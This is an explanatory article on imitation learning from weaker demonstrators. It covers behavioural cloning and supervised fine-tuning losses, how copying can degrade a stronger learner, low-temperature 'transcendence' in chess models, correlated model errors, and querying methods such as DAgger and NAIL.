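# When imitating demonstrations makes a capable model worse

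## What is imitation learning, and when is a demonstrator weak?

Imitation learning trains a program by example. A person or machine performs a task while a computer records each situation and the action that followed. A learning algorithm then adjusts the program until it tends to act in the same way. The person or machine that performs the task is the demonstrator (many papers say "expert", or "teacher" when it is another model), and the program being trained is the learner. The method suits tasks that are easier to show than to score, such as grasping an object, driving a car or answering a question politely.

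*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) traces imitation learning to the late 1980s and to ALVINN, an early self-driving system that turned visual input directly into control commands. In another early case, described in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001), three people each flew a simulated aircraft thirty times through a set plan, from take-off to landing, while software logged their control actions, about 90,000 events in all. A second program condensed each pilot's logs into if-then rules, which then flew the plane. Today the largest imitation learners are language models, which copy answers written by people or other models.

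Imitation learning normally aims to match the demonstrator. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe the idea that an imitator might outperform its expert as a common point of confusion, because the method does not generally aim for that. Under some conditions, though, demonstrations can still produce a better player than any demonstrator. Matching the demonstrator helps a novice a great deal, but the same training tends to worsen a learner that already performs as well or better, and how much depends on exactly what the training rewards.

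### Policies, trajectories and returns

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In a given chess position, for example, a player might castle 70% of the time and push a pawn the other 30%. A trajectory is one full sequence of situations and actions, such as a whole game or a complete written answer, and its return is the total reward it earns. If a win counts as 1 and anything else as 0, a policy that wins six games in ten has an average, or expected, return of 0.6. Foster, Block and Misra write the expected return of a policy π as J(π) in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024).

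The advantage of an action is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that situation. It equals the expected return from taking the action and then following the policy, minus the expected return from simply following the policy. If a player wins 60% of games from a position but 70% after moving the rook, the rook move has an advantage of +0.10. A queen move that leaves a 20% chance of winning has an advantage of −0.40.

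### One loss under two names

Behavioural cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. It ignores returns and treats the recorded pairs of situation and action as an exercise in prediction. Where the learner chooses from a fixed list of actions, the usual loss (the quantity that training makes as small as possible) is

loss = − Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is the action the demonstrator took there, and the sum runs over every step of every recorded trajectory. A learner that gave the demonstrated action a probability of 0.9 pays about 0.1 for that step; one that gave it 0.01 pays about 4.6. Minimising the sum therefore means finding the policy under which the demonstrations would have been most likely. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, gives the squared distance between the two actions as the common substitute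 when actions are continuous, like a steering angle.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the standard way of teaching an already trained language model from written answers. Such a model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) sets out the translation: the situation is the prompt plus the answer so far, and the action is the next token. Put those into the formula above and the result is

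loss = − Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

with x for the prompt and y for the demonstrated answer. This is the SFT loss. Apart from details such as averaging over tokens instead of summing, SFT is behavioural cloning with a vocabulary for a joystick, and results about cloned pilots and chess players bear on language models too.

Neither formula contains a reward. Reinforcement learning trains on the returns from the learner's own attempts. It commonly weights the log-probability of each action by its estimated advantage, which makes good actions more likely and bad ones less likely. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* shows that SFT amounts to the same update on a fixed dataset with every advantage set to 1, so the demonstrator's blunders count as much as its best moves.

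Imitation training corrects a model most strongly on the demonstrated tokens it found least likely, which makes matters worse for a strong learner. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) gives the gradient, which sets the direction and strength of the correction to the model's raw token scores, as the model's probabilities minus a target that is 1 for the demonstrated token and 0 for all others. The correction to the demonstrated token's score therefore has size 0.01 if the model gave that token a probability of 0.99, and 0.98 if the probability was 0.02. A novice may find good tokens unlikely and learn a great deal from them. But a capable model may find a token unlikely because the token is a mistake, and the loss depends only on the token's probability, so it treats both cases the same way.

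### What an exact copy would be

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a demonstrator D and a learner L in one situation it is

KL(D ‖ L) = Σ D(a) log [D(a) / L(a)]

summed over the possible actions. Suppose the demonstrator turns right at a crossroads 80% of the time and left 20%, while the learner tosses a coin. The divergence is then about 0.19, and it falls to zero only when the learner also turns right 80% of the time. Order matters: with the learner's distribution first, the same pair gives about 0.22.

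*Distill Where You Fail* (2026) states that SFT on a teacher's answers minimises this divergence, with the teacher as its first argument, because the divergence and the average loss differ only by a term the student cannot change. Each recording holds one choice, such as "turned right", but many recordings together show the 80/20 split. With unlimited data and enough flexibility to fit it, the learner therefore ends up with the demonstrator's policy, including its errors in their original proportions.

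Real training stops well short of that, and it covers only some situations. Data is on-policy when the situations come from the learner's own behaviour and off-policy when they come from someone else's. *On-Policy Distillation*, an article by the AI company Thinking Machines, likens on-policy data to studying your own chess games and off-policy data to watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice ends up in. Cloning and SFT usually use off-policy data. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that low imitation error does not guarantee success at the task, because one misaligned grasp can lead to a scene that no demonstration covers. "Off-policy" describes where data came from, not how good it is, so a stronger model's answers and a weaker model's answers are equally off-policy.

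### Weak compared with whom?

Santana notes that behavioural cloning assumes the expert acts optimally. Foster and colleagues instead allow the expert to be any policy. They can do so because they measure success only by how close the learner's return comes to the expert's, which makes sense whether the expert is good or bad.

Whether a demonstrator is weak depends on the learner. A club chess player is a strong demonstrator for a beginner but a weak one for a master. In the broadest sense, a demonstrator is weak when its expected return over all tasks is below the learner's, though it may still be better than the learner at some tasks. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih et al., 2022) gives the example of one person who is good at washing dishes and another who is good at vacuuming, and its method estimates each demonstrator's expertise in each situation.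 At the finest level, a demonstrator can be weak at a single step. A strong player may win a game despite making a move with a negative advantage for the learner, and a player who loses to a blunder may have made thirty excellent moves before it.

How a demonstrator goes wrong also matters. A random slip varies from one occasion to the next, like a typing error. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models a demonstrator who, at each step, follows a good policy with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution. Even at an average of one slip per hundred steps, only about 37% of hundred-step trajectories contain no slip. Still, slips are comparatively easy to remove when the right action remains the most common one in the demonstrations. Bain and Sammut report a "clean-up effect" in their simulator, where the rule-learning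 program pruned the pilots' inconsistent corrections and the resulting autopilot flew very smoothly.

A systematic error recurs whenever the same situation does. If a pilot always begins the turn too late, the record of those turns is consistent, and you can't tell from the record alone whether the late turn is a habit or a skill.

An experiment in *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) shows that the harm from a demonstrator's errors depends on how they are spread across the wrong answers. The researchers fine-tuned a language model on multiple-choice answers from three simulated annotators, one right 90% of the time and two right only 10% of the time, with each wrong answer drawn at random from the wrong options. If the three share the questions equally, about 37% of the training labels are correct. On a test with four options, ordinary fine-tuning still reached 61.4%, against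 71.6% for the same model trained on true labels. On a test with two options, it reached 26.3%, against 77.8%. This is likely because, with four options, each wrong answer gets only about 21% of the labels, so the right answer is still the most common. With two options, every error falls on the same wrong answer, which gets 63% of the labels and outnumbers the right one.

### The 80/60 example

Suppose a learner solves 80% of a set of tasks and its demonstrator solves 60%. After training, the learner handles a fraction *a* of the tasks as the demonstrator would and the rest as it did before. Its success rate is

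(1 − a) × 80 + a × 60 = 80 − 20a percent.

With complete imitation (a = 1), the capable model solves 60%, which is 20 points lower than where it started. A novice that starts at 10% and trains on the same demonstrations with the same loss follows 10 + 50a, so complete imitation raises its score by 50 points. The outcomes differ only because the two models started at different levels.

The model is crude. It assumes that copying happens task by task and to the same extent everywhere, and it leaves out any new mistakes that come from blending two ways of working. It also doesn't account for which tasks the learner copies. Suppose half the tasks are algebra, where the learner solves 90% and the demonstrator 40%, and half are geometry, where the learner solves 70% and the demonstrator 80%. The averages are still 80% for the learner and 60% for the demonstrator. Yet a learner that copied the demonstrator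 only on geometry would reach 85% overall, five points above where it started, even though the demonstrator is weaker on average.

Halfway imitation shows why a claim that training "worked" needs a reference point. At a = 0.5 the capable learner solves 70% of the tasks. It beats its demonstrator by ten points, and it has lost ten points of its own. The novice at the same stage solves 35%, which is 25 points below the demonstrator and 25 above where it began. So there are two comparisons to keep apart:

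- **Against the demonstrator:** does the trained learner earn a higher return than the party it copied?
- **Against the learner before training:** does it earn a higher return than it did at the start?

Much of the theory of imitation compares the trained learner only with the demonstrator, not with the learner before training. Foster and colleagues, for instance, study regret, which is the demonstrator's expected return minus the trained learner's. A learner that fell from 80% to the demonstrator's 60% would have zero regret.

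### What else a supervisor can supply

Demonstrations are one of several kinds of supervision, and giving the others requires different abilities. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) formally defines scores, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. The table adds the plain labels that Ghiasvand and colleagues used.

| Kind of supervision | What the supervisor supplies | What the supervisor must be able to do |
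| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstration | A trajectory to copy | Perform the task |
| Score | A number for one attempt, such as 7 out of 10 | Judge an attempt on a fixed scale |
| Ranking | An order between two or more attempts | Tell the better from the worse |
| Label | The right answer or category for one input | Find the answer, without showing the steps |
| Correction on request | A better action in a situation the learner has reached | Act well in situations of the learner's making |

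Corrections and demonstrations both consist of actions, but *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes them by scope. A demonstration usually spans a whole episode, while a correction spans just a few steps. Corrections on request are also tied to the learner's own trajectories, so they cover on-policy situations.

For a weak supervisor, the important difference is between the first and third rows. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options. A ranking of two attempts is a choice between them and implies only that the chosen one earns at least as much reward as the other. A demonstration is a choice from all the trajectories the person could have produced, so in its strict form it implies that no possible trajectory is better. (The full model softens this with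 a parameter for how reliably the person chooses well.) When the learner can already do better than the demonstrator, the strict reading is false. The same person's ranking of two attempts may still be correct, even if both are beyond anything they could have produced.

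## Can a perfect copy beat the people it copies?

A perfect copy of one demonstrator is only as good as that demonstrator. Most training data comes from many demonstrators, though, and a perfect copy of the group acts, in each situation, like a member picked at random. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that such a copy can't beat the best demonstrator. They also show that changing how the trained model picks its actions can give it a higher expected reward than its best demonstrator, an outcome they call "transcendence".

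### The ceiling argument

Suppose there are k demonstrators with policies f₁ … fₖ, and each situation x in the training data comes with an action y from one of them, drawn at random with equal chances. If the model can fit any distribution, minimising the imitation loss gives it the plain average of their policies:

f̂(y | x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y | x)

The expected reward of a policy is a sum of rewards, each weighted by the probability of the action that earns it. It is therefore linear in those probabilities, and averaging the policies averages their rewards. With R for expected reward,

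R(f̂) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

because an average can't exceed the largest number in it. If three players choose well 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, their perfect copy does so 60% of the time. It beats the weakest player and loses to the strongest.

More data or a bigger model wouldn't help, since the argument already assumes unlimited data and model size. It also assumes that every demonstrator is equally likely to answer any given question, which isn't true of real writers. And it treats each situation as a separate problem, so it ignores how one mistake in a long game leads to the next.

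### Low temperature as a vote

A trained model supplies probabilities, and a separate step draws an action from them. That step has a setting called the temperature, τ, which reshapes the probabilities p before the draw:

p_τ(a) = p(a)^(1/τ) / Σ p(b)^(1/τ)

At τ = 1, the model acts on the probabilities it learned. Lowering τ below 1 makes likely actions more likely, and as τ approaches zero, the model always takes its most probable action. *Transcendence* uses a slightly different formula in its proofs, with the same limit. When τ is below 1, the reward is no longer linear in the learned distribution, so the ceiling argument doesn't apply.

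Suppose three chess players each find the single best move in a position 40% of the time. The other 60% of the time, Ann loses a knight, Bea pushes the wrong pawn and Cem castles into an attack. A model that perfectly copies the three as a group gives 40% probability to the best move and 20% to each blunder. At a sampling temperature of τ = 1, it plays the best move 40% of the time, as each player does. With τ near zero, it plays the best move almost every time, because each blunder is less likely than the best move.

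Each recorded move is in effect a vote. If each player meets the position 100 times, the best move gets 120 votes and each blunder gets 60. Zhang and colleagues call this a majority vote, although the winner only needs more votes than any other move. Asking each player for one favourite move would not have worked, because each player's most frequent move is a blunder. A copy of Ann alone, run at low temperature, would lose the knight every time.

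Now suppose all three make the same mistake, so that the copy assigns 40% probability to the best move and 60% to one blunder. The table shows how often the copy plays the best move in each case.

| Temperature | Three different blunders | One shared blunder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 16% |
| close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

Suppose a learner was already better than the three players and found the best move 80% of the time before training. Becoming an exact copy of them would lower that to 40% at τ = 1. At low temperature, it would rise to 100% if the players' blunders differ, or fall to 0% if they coincide. A group of weaker players can therefore improve a stronger learner, at least in principle.

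Lowering the temperature does not guarantee that the copy will beat the best demonstrator. Zhang and colleagues prove (their Proposition 2) that every sufficiently low temperature beats the best demonstrator if and only if always taking the most probable action does, which depends on the group of demonstrators.

### Two cases where the vote is always right

The simplest favourable case has only one demonstrator. In Proposition 3 of *Transcendence*, the demonstrator knows the best action but, with probability ρ, picks an action uniformly at random. Suppose a chess position has 20 legal moves, one of them best, and ρ is 0.9. The demonstrator plays the best move 14.5% of the time (10% on purpose and 4.5% by luck) and each of the other 19 moves 4.5% of the time. The demonstrator plays badly, but the best move is still the most common one, so a perfect copy at low temperature never errs. The autopilots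 that flew more smoothly than their pilots, described in the previous section, benefited from a similar effect.

The result assumes that the demonstrator's underlying habit is optimal and that all wrong moves are equally likely. The proof would still hold if some wrong moves were more likely than others, as long as the best action remained the most likely of all. It would fail if the demonstrator made a systematic error, such as the pilot's late turn, because a copy at low temperature would make that error every time.

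Proposition 4 covers demonstrators with different specialities. It divides the situations into k separate fields and assigns each field one demonstrator, who is always right in that field and guesses uniformly in the others. With four specialists and ten possible answers to each question, the right answer makes up 32.5% of the demonstrated answers (25% from the specialist who knows it and 7.5% from the others' lucky guesses), and each wrong answer makes up 7.5%. If the test covers the four fields equally, each specialist scores 32.5% overall. The copy also scores 32.5% at τ = 1, but it scores 100% at low temperature.

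The proposition assumes that people guess blindly outside their field. If the three non-specialists all believed the same myth, it would make up 75% of the answers, and they would outvote the specialist in every field. The proposition also requires the test to cover at least two fields, because a specialist is already perfect on a test of their field alone.

### The chess models

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained three language models on chess games from the free site Lichess. The full database held about a billion games from January to October 2023. One model was trained only on games between players rated below 1000, another on games below 1300, and the third on games below 1500. The ratings use the Glicko-2 system, in which an average player is rated around 1500. Each model had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the text of a game character by character. None was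 given the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

The researchers then had each model play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess engine Stockfish, at temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five tries lost the game. At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, well above anyone whose games they had seen. At higher temperatures the advantage shrank or disappeared, as the theory predicts. But the model capped at 1500 never exceeded its cap.

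All three models started from scratch, so the experiment only compares them with the demonstrators. It doesn't show how training on the same games would affect a model that already played at 1500.

Most of the improvement came from a minority of positions. The researchers took 100 games that the 1000-capped model had played at low temperature and sampled 100 alternatives to each move at τ = 1. By Stockfish's estimates, the lower temperature raised the probability of winning by an average of about 2 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 in some positions. The model also matched Stockfish's first choice on 29.6% of moves, up from 22.6%. This fits a familiar pattern in weak chess, in which a player does reasonably well for most of the game and then loses because of one blunder.

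Why did the third model fail? The explanation in *Transcendence* is a lack of diversity: a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random slips. To check this, the researchers measured how varied the moves were in each dataset, using normalised entropy:

H = − Σ p(a) log₂ p(a) / log₂ (number of legal moves)

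The measure is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally common. Its average over roughly 3,000 common positions per dataset fell as the rating cap rose, as expected.

This is weak evidence for the explanation. Most positions after move 16 occur only once in the data, so the measure covers mainly openings and some endgames. Entropy shows only how widely the moves vary, not whether players make the same mistakes. Stronger players will also agree more just because they find the good move more often.

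The models may also have plateaued at 1500 because they could not play much better. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) trained models of the same size on grandmasters' games. Those models forfeited 13% to 22% of their games under a stricter rule that ended a game at the first illegal move. Blocking illegal moves raised the scores of the five best by 11 to 15 percentage points. A model that can't keep track of the board may hit a limit unrelated to the players it copies.

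Results from an older family of chess models are also evidence against diversity as the full explanation. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues trained nine models on human games, one for each rating level from 1100 to 1900, and report that every model plays above the level it copied. They compare the 1100 model to a committee of 1100-rated players. Zhang and Malach, who worked on the *Transcendence* paper, rate that model at around 1500 in a 2024 blog post of the same name and call it their main inspiration. If the models trained on 1500- and 1900-rated players also outplay them, players at those levels can't be too alike for voting to help.

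The gain seems to fade at higher ratings. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, a 2024 paper on the human-imitating model Allie, finds that when Allie always plays its most probable move, it is considerably stronger than players rated below 2100 but loses 75% of its games against players rated above 2400.

### Mistakes the whole crowd makes

Voting removes the errors that differ from person to person and keeps the ones people share. Many errors in chess are shared. Anderson and colleagues show a position with a tempting but wrong pawn move. According to their models, players stop making it only at a rating of around 1500, so a vote among weaker players would choose it. Even when a player makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts the exact mistake more than a quarter of the time. Random slips would be far harder to predict with dozens of legal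 moves available.

A larger crowd doesn't cure this. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of N voters who are right, if each is right with probability p and any two voters' correctness has correlation ρ (here a correlation, not the slip rate above):

variance = p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

When ρ = 0, the variance shrinks towards zero as the number of voters grows. When ρ = 0.2, the result from a hundred voters has the same variance as the result from about 4.8 independent voters, and adding more voters can never bring the variance below that of 5 independent ones.

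Language models now write much of the text that other language models copy, and their mistakes overlap heavily. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. The overlap was larger between more accurate models, even ones from different companies. Demonstrations from five strong models may therefore provide far fewer than five independent votes.

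When models make the same errors, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and those that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The models answered directly, and nobody trained a copy on their answers, but a perfect copy sampled at low temperature would have given the same majority answers.

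At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the models' answers usually included the right one, but the vote failed to select it. But *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all 17 models tested were wrong on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, which limits the accuracy of any method of choosing among their answers to 94.8%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, by contrast, at least one of 52 models was right on each of the 130 questions that all of them answered.

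### Knowing whom to copy

A perfect copy can also beat the people it copies if they write more often about the subjects they know best. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) drop the assumption that each demonstrator is equally likely to answer a given question. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% in the other. On a test split evenly between law and medicine, each scores 70%. If 90% of the training text in each field comes from its own specialist, a perfect copy sampled at τ = 1, with no voting, scores 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86%.

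For two demonstrators a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that beating both in this way requires

E[(r(a) − r(b)) × (g(a) − g(b))] > 0

where r is each one's expected reward on a question, g is the chance that the training answer to it came from that person, and E averages over the test questions. Put plainly, people must tend to write more where they know more than the other. If the lawyer wrote mostly about medicine and the doctor mostly about law, in the same proportions, the copy would score 54%. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, points to conspiracy theories and pseudoscience as subjects on which the most talkative people may be the least accurate.

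Abreu and colleagues tested both routes with simulated experts who wrote paragraphs of facts about fictional people and places. In the voting test, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. A small language model trained on 100 such experts answered over 80% of questions correctly at low temperature, but was only about as accurate as the experts at τ = 1. In the specialist test, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in particular areas. With enough experts, the model scored nearly perfectly, and it did better the more closely the experts kept to what they knew.

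Frisoni and colleagues built a chess model that selects which players to copy in each position. They made copies of one model, trained each on a different grandmaster's moves, and joined the five best with a router, a small trained component that sets how much weight each copy gets. Only the two copies with the most weight contribute. Against Stockfish's lowest level, with a draw counting as half a win, the original model scored 54.1% and the best single copy 65.6%. The combined model gained 15 points over the original, for a score of about 69%. It also beat versions whose parts had learned from random mixtures of the same games, so keeping the players separate seems to have helped.

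The combined model is still not better than a grandmaster, and it is far weaker than the people it copied. They had an average rating of 2817 and would lose almost no games to an engine at its weakest setting. Frisoni and colleagues measured a gain only over the model's earlier version and over each separate copy.

A model that only chooses which person to copy can at best match whoever is right on each question. Cunningham separates beating the best person overall from beating the best person on every question, and argues that imitation easily achieves the first but needs something more for the second. One candidate is combining facts that no single person has. If one expert knows only where a woman was born and another knows only who is mayor of that town, neither can name the mayor of her birthplace, but a model that combines the two facts can.

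Abreu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on single facts from many simulated experts, plus 80,000 two-step facts that individual experts knew. On two-step questions that no expert could answer, the model scored 34%, compared with 20% for a simple guessing shortcut. Varying the wording of the single facts raised its score to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it above 60%, largely because each step then became a question that some expert could answer. The experts never wrote anything false, so the test doesn't show how well a model could combine facts from people who are often wrong.

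## Does more data from an error-prone demonstrator help?

The results so far treat each situation as a separate problem. In a long task, one mistake changes every situation that follows, and the learner may learn very little from a recording made after an early mistake, so collecting more recordings helps only slowly. Asking the same error-prone demonstrator what to do in situations the learner reaches can help much faster.

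### How errors compound

Suppose a learner copies a flawless demonstrator but picks a different action in one step per thousand. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, a 100-step task would contain 0.1 mistakes on average. But a mistake can put the learner in a situation that no demonstration covers, where it may keep making mistakes.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) analyzes the case where a learner never recovers from a mistake. If the error rate per step is ε, the first mistake falls on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and the learner loses that step and every later one. At ε = 0.001, it loses an average of 4.9 steps in a task of 100 and 19 in a task of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of lost steps. In general, the learner's total loss over H steps can exceed the demonstrator's by up to H²ε, if the loss at each step is between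 0 and 1.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Record the demonstrator and train a first learner on the recordings.
2. Let the learner perform the task, and have the demonstrator label every situation it reaches with the right action.
3. Add these labels to all the earlier data, retrain and repeat.

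The learner now practises on its own mistakes. It falls short of the demonstrator by at most about uHε, where ε is the error rate in situations the learner reaches and u is the largest shortfall one wrong action can cause if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. When mistakes are easy to correct, as when a driver drifts out of lane and steers back, u is small and the shortfall grows only in proportion to H. If a mistake can't be undone, as when a climber falls, u can be as large as H and the guarantee is no better than for plain cloning. *Toward the Fundamental Limits* proves that without some such condition, even a learner that can query the demonstrator can't avoid the H² growth.

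### When length doesn't matter

The H² bound takes the error rate per step as given. Foster and colleagues instead ask how many recordings a learner needs. For a demonstrator that always takes the same action in the same situation, they prove that behavioural cloning with the usual log-probability loss satisfies

J(D) − J(L) ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here D is the demonstrator, L is the learner, n is the number of recordings, R is the largest possible total reward, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The length H doesn't appear. With a million candidate policies, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 140/n. So 14,000 recordings keep the loss to 0.01, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000.

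The proof uses the chance that learner and demonstrator disagree anywhere in a trajectory. They pass through the same situations until they first disagree, so this chance is the same whichever of them is acting. A learner that rarely disagrees with the demonstrator on the recordings will therefore also rarely disagree when it acts alone. The loss sums log-probabilities over whole trajectories, and minimising it makes the chance of any disagreement fall in proportion to 1/n.

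This result holds only if the candidate policies include the demonstrator's own. The learner must also reuse the same parameters at every step, as language models do, because otherwise |Π| grows with H. The total reward must stay bounded as H grows. If every step can earn a point, R equals H and the loss grows in proportion to length. For demonstrators that act partly at random, the loss shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n.

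Under these conditions, Foster and colleagues prove that no method of querying the demonstrator does better in general, though querying can help in special cases. Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. A simulated walker and a learner playing the Atari game Beamrider did not need more recordings when episodes were longer. A model that had to close open brackets in the right order did worse on longer sequences, which required a more complex network to represent the demonstrator.

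Imitation is harder for robots because a learned steering angle never exactly matches the demonstrator's. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that a smooth, deterministic learner can make errors that grow exponentially with H, even when the demonstrator is flawless and the system settles on its own after a disturbance. On one simulated system built to be difficult, controllers that did nothing or acted at random eventually strayed less than every learned one. Predicting several actions at once and using diffusion policies, which can represent several ways of acting, both reduced the problem. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that sufficiently varied demonstrations let even simple cloning avoid this exponential growth.

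### A good policy that slips

Foster and colleagues measure the learner only against the party it copied, errors included. Sriraman and colleagues set a harder target. They write the policy of their slip-prone demonstrator, described earlier, as

π_η = (1 − η)π* + ην

where π* is the good policy, η the chance of a slip at each step and ν the noise distribution. The learner sees only π_η, but its score is its distance from π*. At first, they even assume that the learner knows η and ν.

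The chance that a recording of H steps contains no slip is (1 − η)^H. At η = 0.02, this is about 13% for 100 steps, one in 24,000 for 500 steps, and one in 590 million for 1,000 steps.

Clean recordings matter most when a slip spoils everything after it. Picture a corridor of H rooms in which one action leads to the next room and any other leads to a dead end. Two candidate policies agree in every room except the last, and the learner has to find out which of them is π*. A recording can help only if it reaches the last room, and a slip on the way ends it in the dead end. This is essentially the example Sriraman and colleagues use to prove that learning from recordings alone can be very expensive. Telling the two policies apart takes on the order of

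n ≈ 1 / (1 − η)^(H+1)

recordings, even though the learner knows the noise exactly and has only two policies to choose from. No algorithm can avoid this, because the information is missing from the recordings.

Their Theorem 6 gives the matching upper bound. For deterministic policies, a version of cloning that accounts for the known noise comes within ε of π* with roughly log|Π| / (ε(1 − η)^(H+2)) recordings. The distance is the squared Hellinger distance between the two policies' trajectories, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. More data helps, but very slowly. At η = 0.02, doubling the number of recordings maintains the same accuracy on tasks only about 34 steps longer.

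This is a worst case. If the demonstrator recovers from slips, the rest of the recording remains useful and shows how to recover. Noise also does little harm when η is well below 1/H, because most recordings then contain no slip.

### Asking instead of watching

Suppose the learner walks down the corridor itself while the demonstrator, as error-prone as before, names an action in each room. The learner always reaches the last room because the two candidates agree on every action before it. At η = 0.02, the demonstrator names the right action there 99% of the time, since half of its slips happen to land on the right action. A few walks are therefore enough to tell which candidate is right, which would take tens of thousands of recordings at 500 steps.

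Sriraman and colleagues turn this into a general argument:

1. The learner's action decides which situation comes next. A slip by the demonstrator therefore produces one wrong label and doesn't spoil the rest of the trajectory.
2. At each situation, the noise makes two different policies look more alike. For deterministic policies, it shrinks the distance between them by a factor of about (1 − η)² at most. In recordings, the chance of even reaching the situation shrinks by a further factor of 1 − η for every earlier step.
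3. If the learner's trajectories differ from those of π*, the difference must begin with a disagreement in some situation that the learner reaches. Matching the demonstrator's noisy answers in those situations, after allowing for the noise, is therefore enough.

At η = 0.02 and 500 steps, the noise multiplies the learner's error by about 1.04 when the learner queries the demonstrator and by up to about 25,000 when it observes demonstrations, ignoring constants common to both cases.

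Their algorithm, NAIL (Noise-robust Aggregation for Imitation Learning), starts with equal weight on every candidate policy. In each round it performs the task with the weighted mixture and asks the demonstrator for an action in every situation it meets. It then raises the weight of the candidates that, with the known noise added, would have been most likely to give those answers. After n rounds, its expected distance from π* is at most on the order of

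H/(1 − η) × √(log|Π| / n)

so the number of rounds it needs grows with H². At η = 0.02, going from 100 steps to 500 multiplies that number by 25. It multiplies the number of recordings needed in the corridor by about 3,200.

In practice, learners rarely know the noise, but a variant called NAILGUN works without this knowledge if π* is deterministic, the slip rate η is at most α, no single action receives more than a share ρ of the slips, and α(1 + ρ) < 1. The right action then has a probability of at least 1 − η and any wrong action has a probability of at most ηρ, so the right action remains the most common. If every slip lands on the same wrong action, then ρ = 1 and the demonstrator must slip less than half the time. The number of rounds NAILGUN needs no longer depends on H.

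### Sums and word problems

In their experiments, Sriraman and colleagues used ordinary gradient training instead of weighting candidates. This makes NAIL a form of on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes an answer and a teacher model gives feedback on each next token. Standard on-policy distillation samples the student's text at temperature 1, whereas NAIL always uses the student's most probable token, which avoids errors from random sampling. The researchers tested both methods with forward KL divergence, which puts the teacher first, and reverse KL divergence, which puts the student first.

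The first task was to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing down each running total. The researchers added noise to a small, perfectly accurate teacher model by replacing its total with a random digit 20% of the time at each step. After the first wrong total, every later one was random too. Only 0.29% of recordings had no errors. Cloning learned nothing from the recordings, and both versions of standard on-policy distillation also failed. Both versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy. With a noiseless teacher, cloning learned fastest, as the result of Foster and colleagues would suggest.

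The noise in this test suits the theory unusually well, because a single error makes everything after it uninformative. The noise also affected the feedback. Once the student had written a wrong total, the teacher's advice was random. This is probably why standard forward distillation stayed near chance even with a noiseless teacher, as the student's own sampling errors made the advice useless. A demonstrator's answers help only if the learner reaches situations that the demonstrator can still handle.

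Cloning worked better with shorter sums and less noise. With three numbers and 20% noise, for instance, 57% of recordings contain no error. In some intermediate cases, a little noise sped up cloning, perhaps because it exposed the learner to a wider range of situations.

The second test used GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The student, a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, solved 9.09% of them before training. The teacher, with one billion parameters, solved 59.89% when sampled at temperature 1 and none at temperature 4, where its answers often broke down into random characters. With the temperature-1 teacher, the forward versions of NAIL and standard distillation both raised the student to about 40%, far above cloning. The small student may be unable to represent the larger teacher's policy, in which case the guarantee for cloning doesn't apply.

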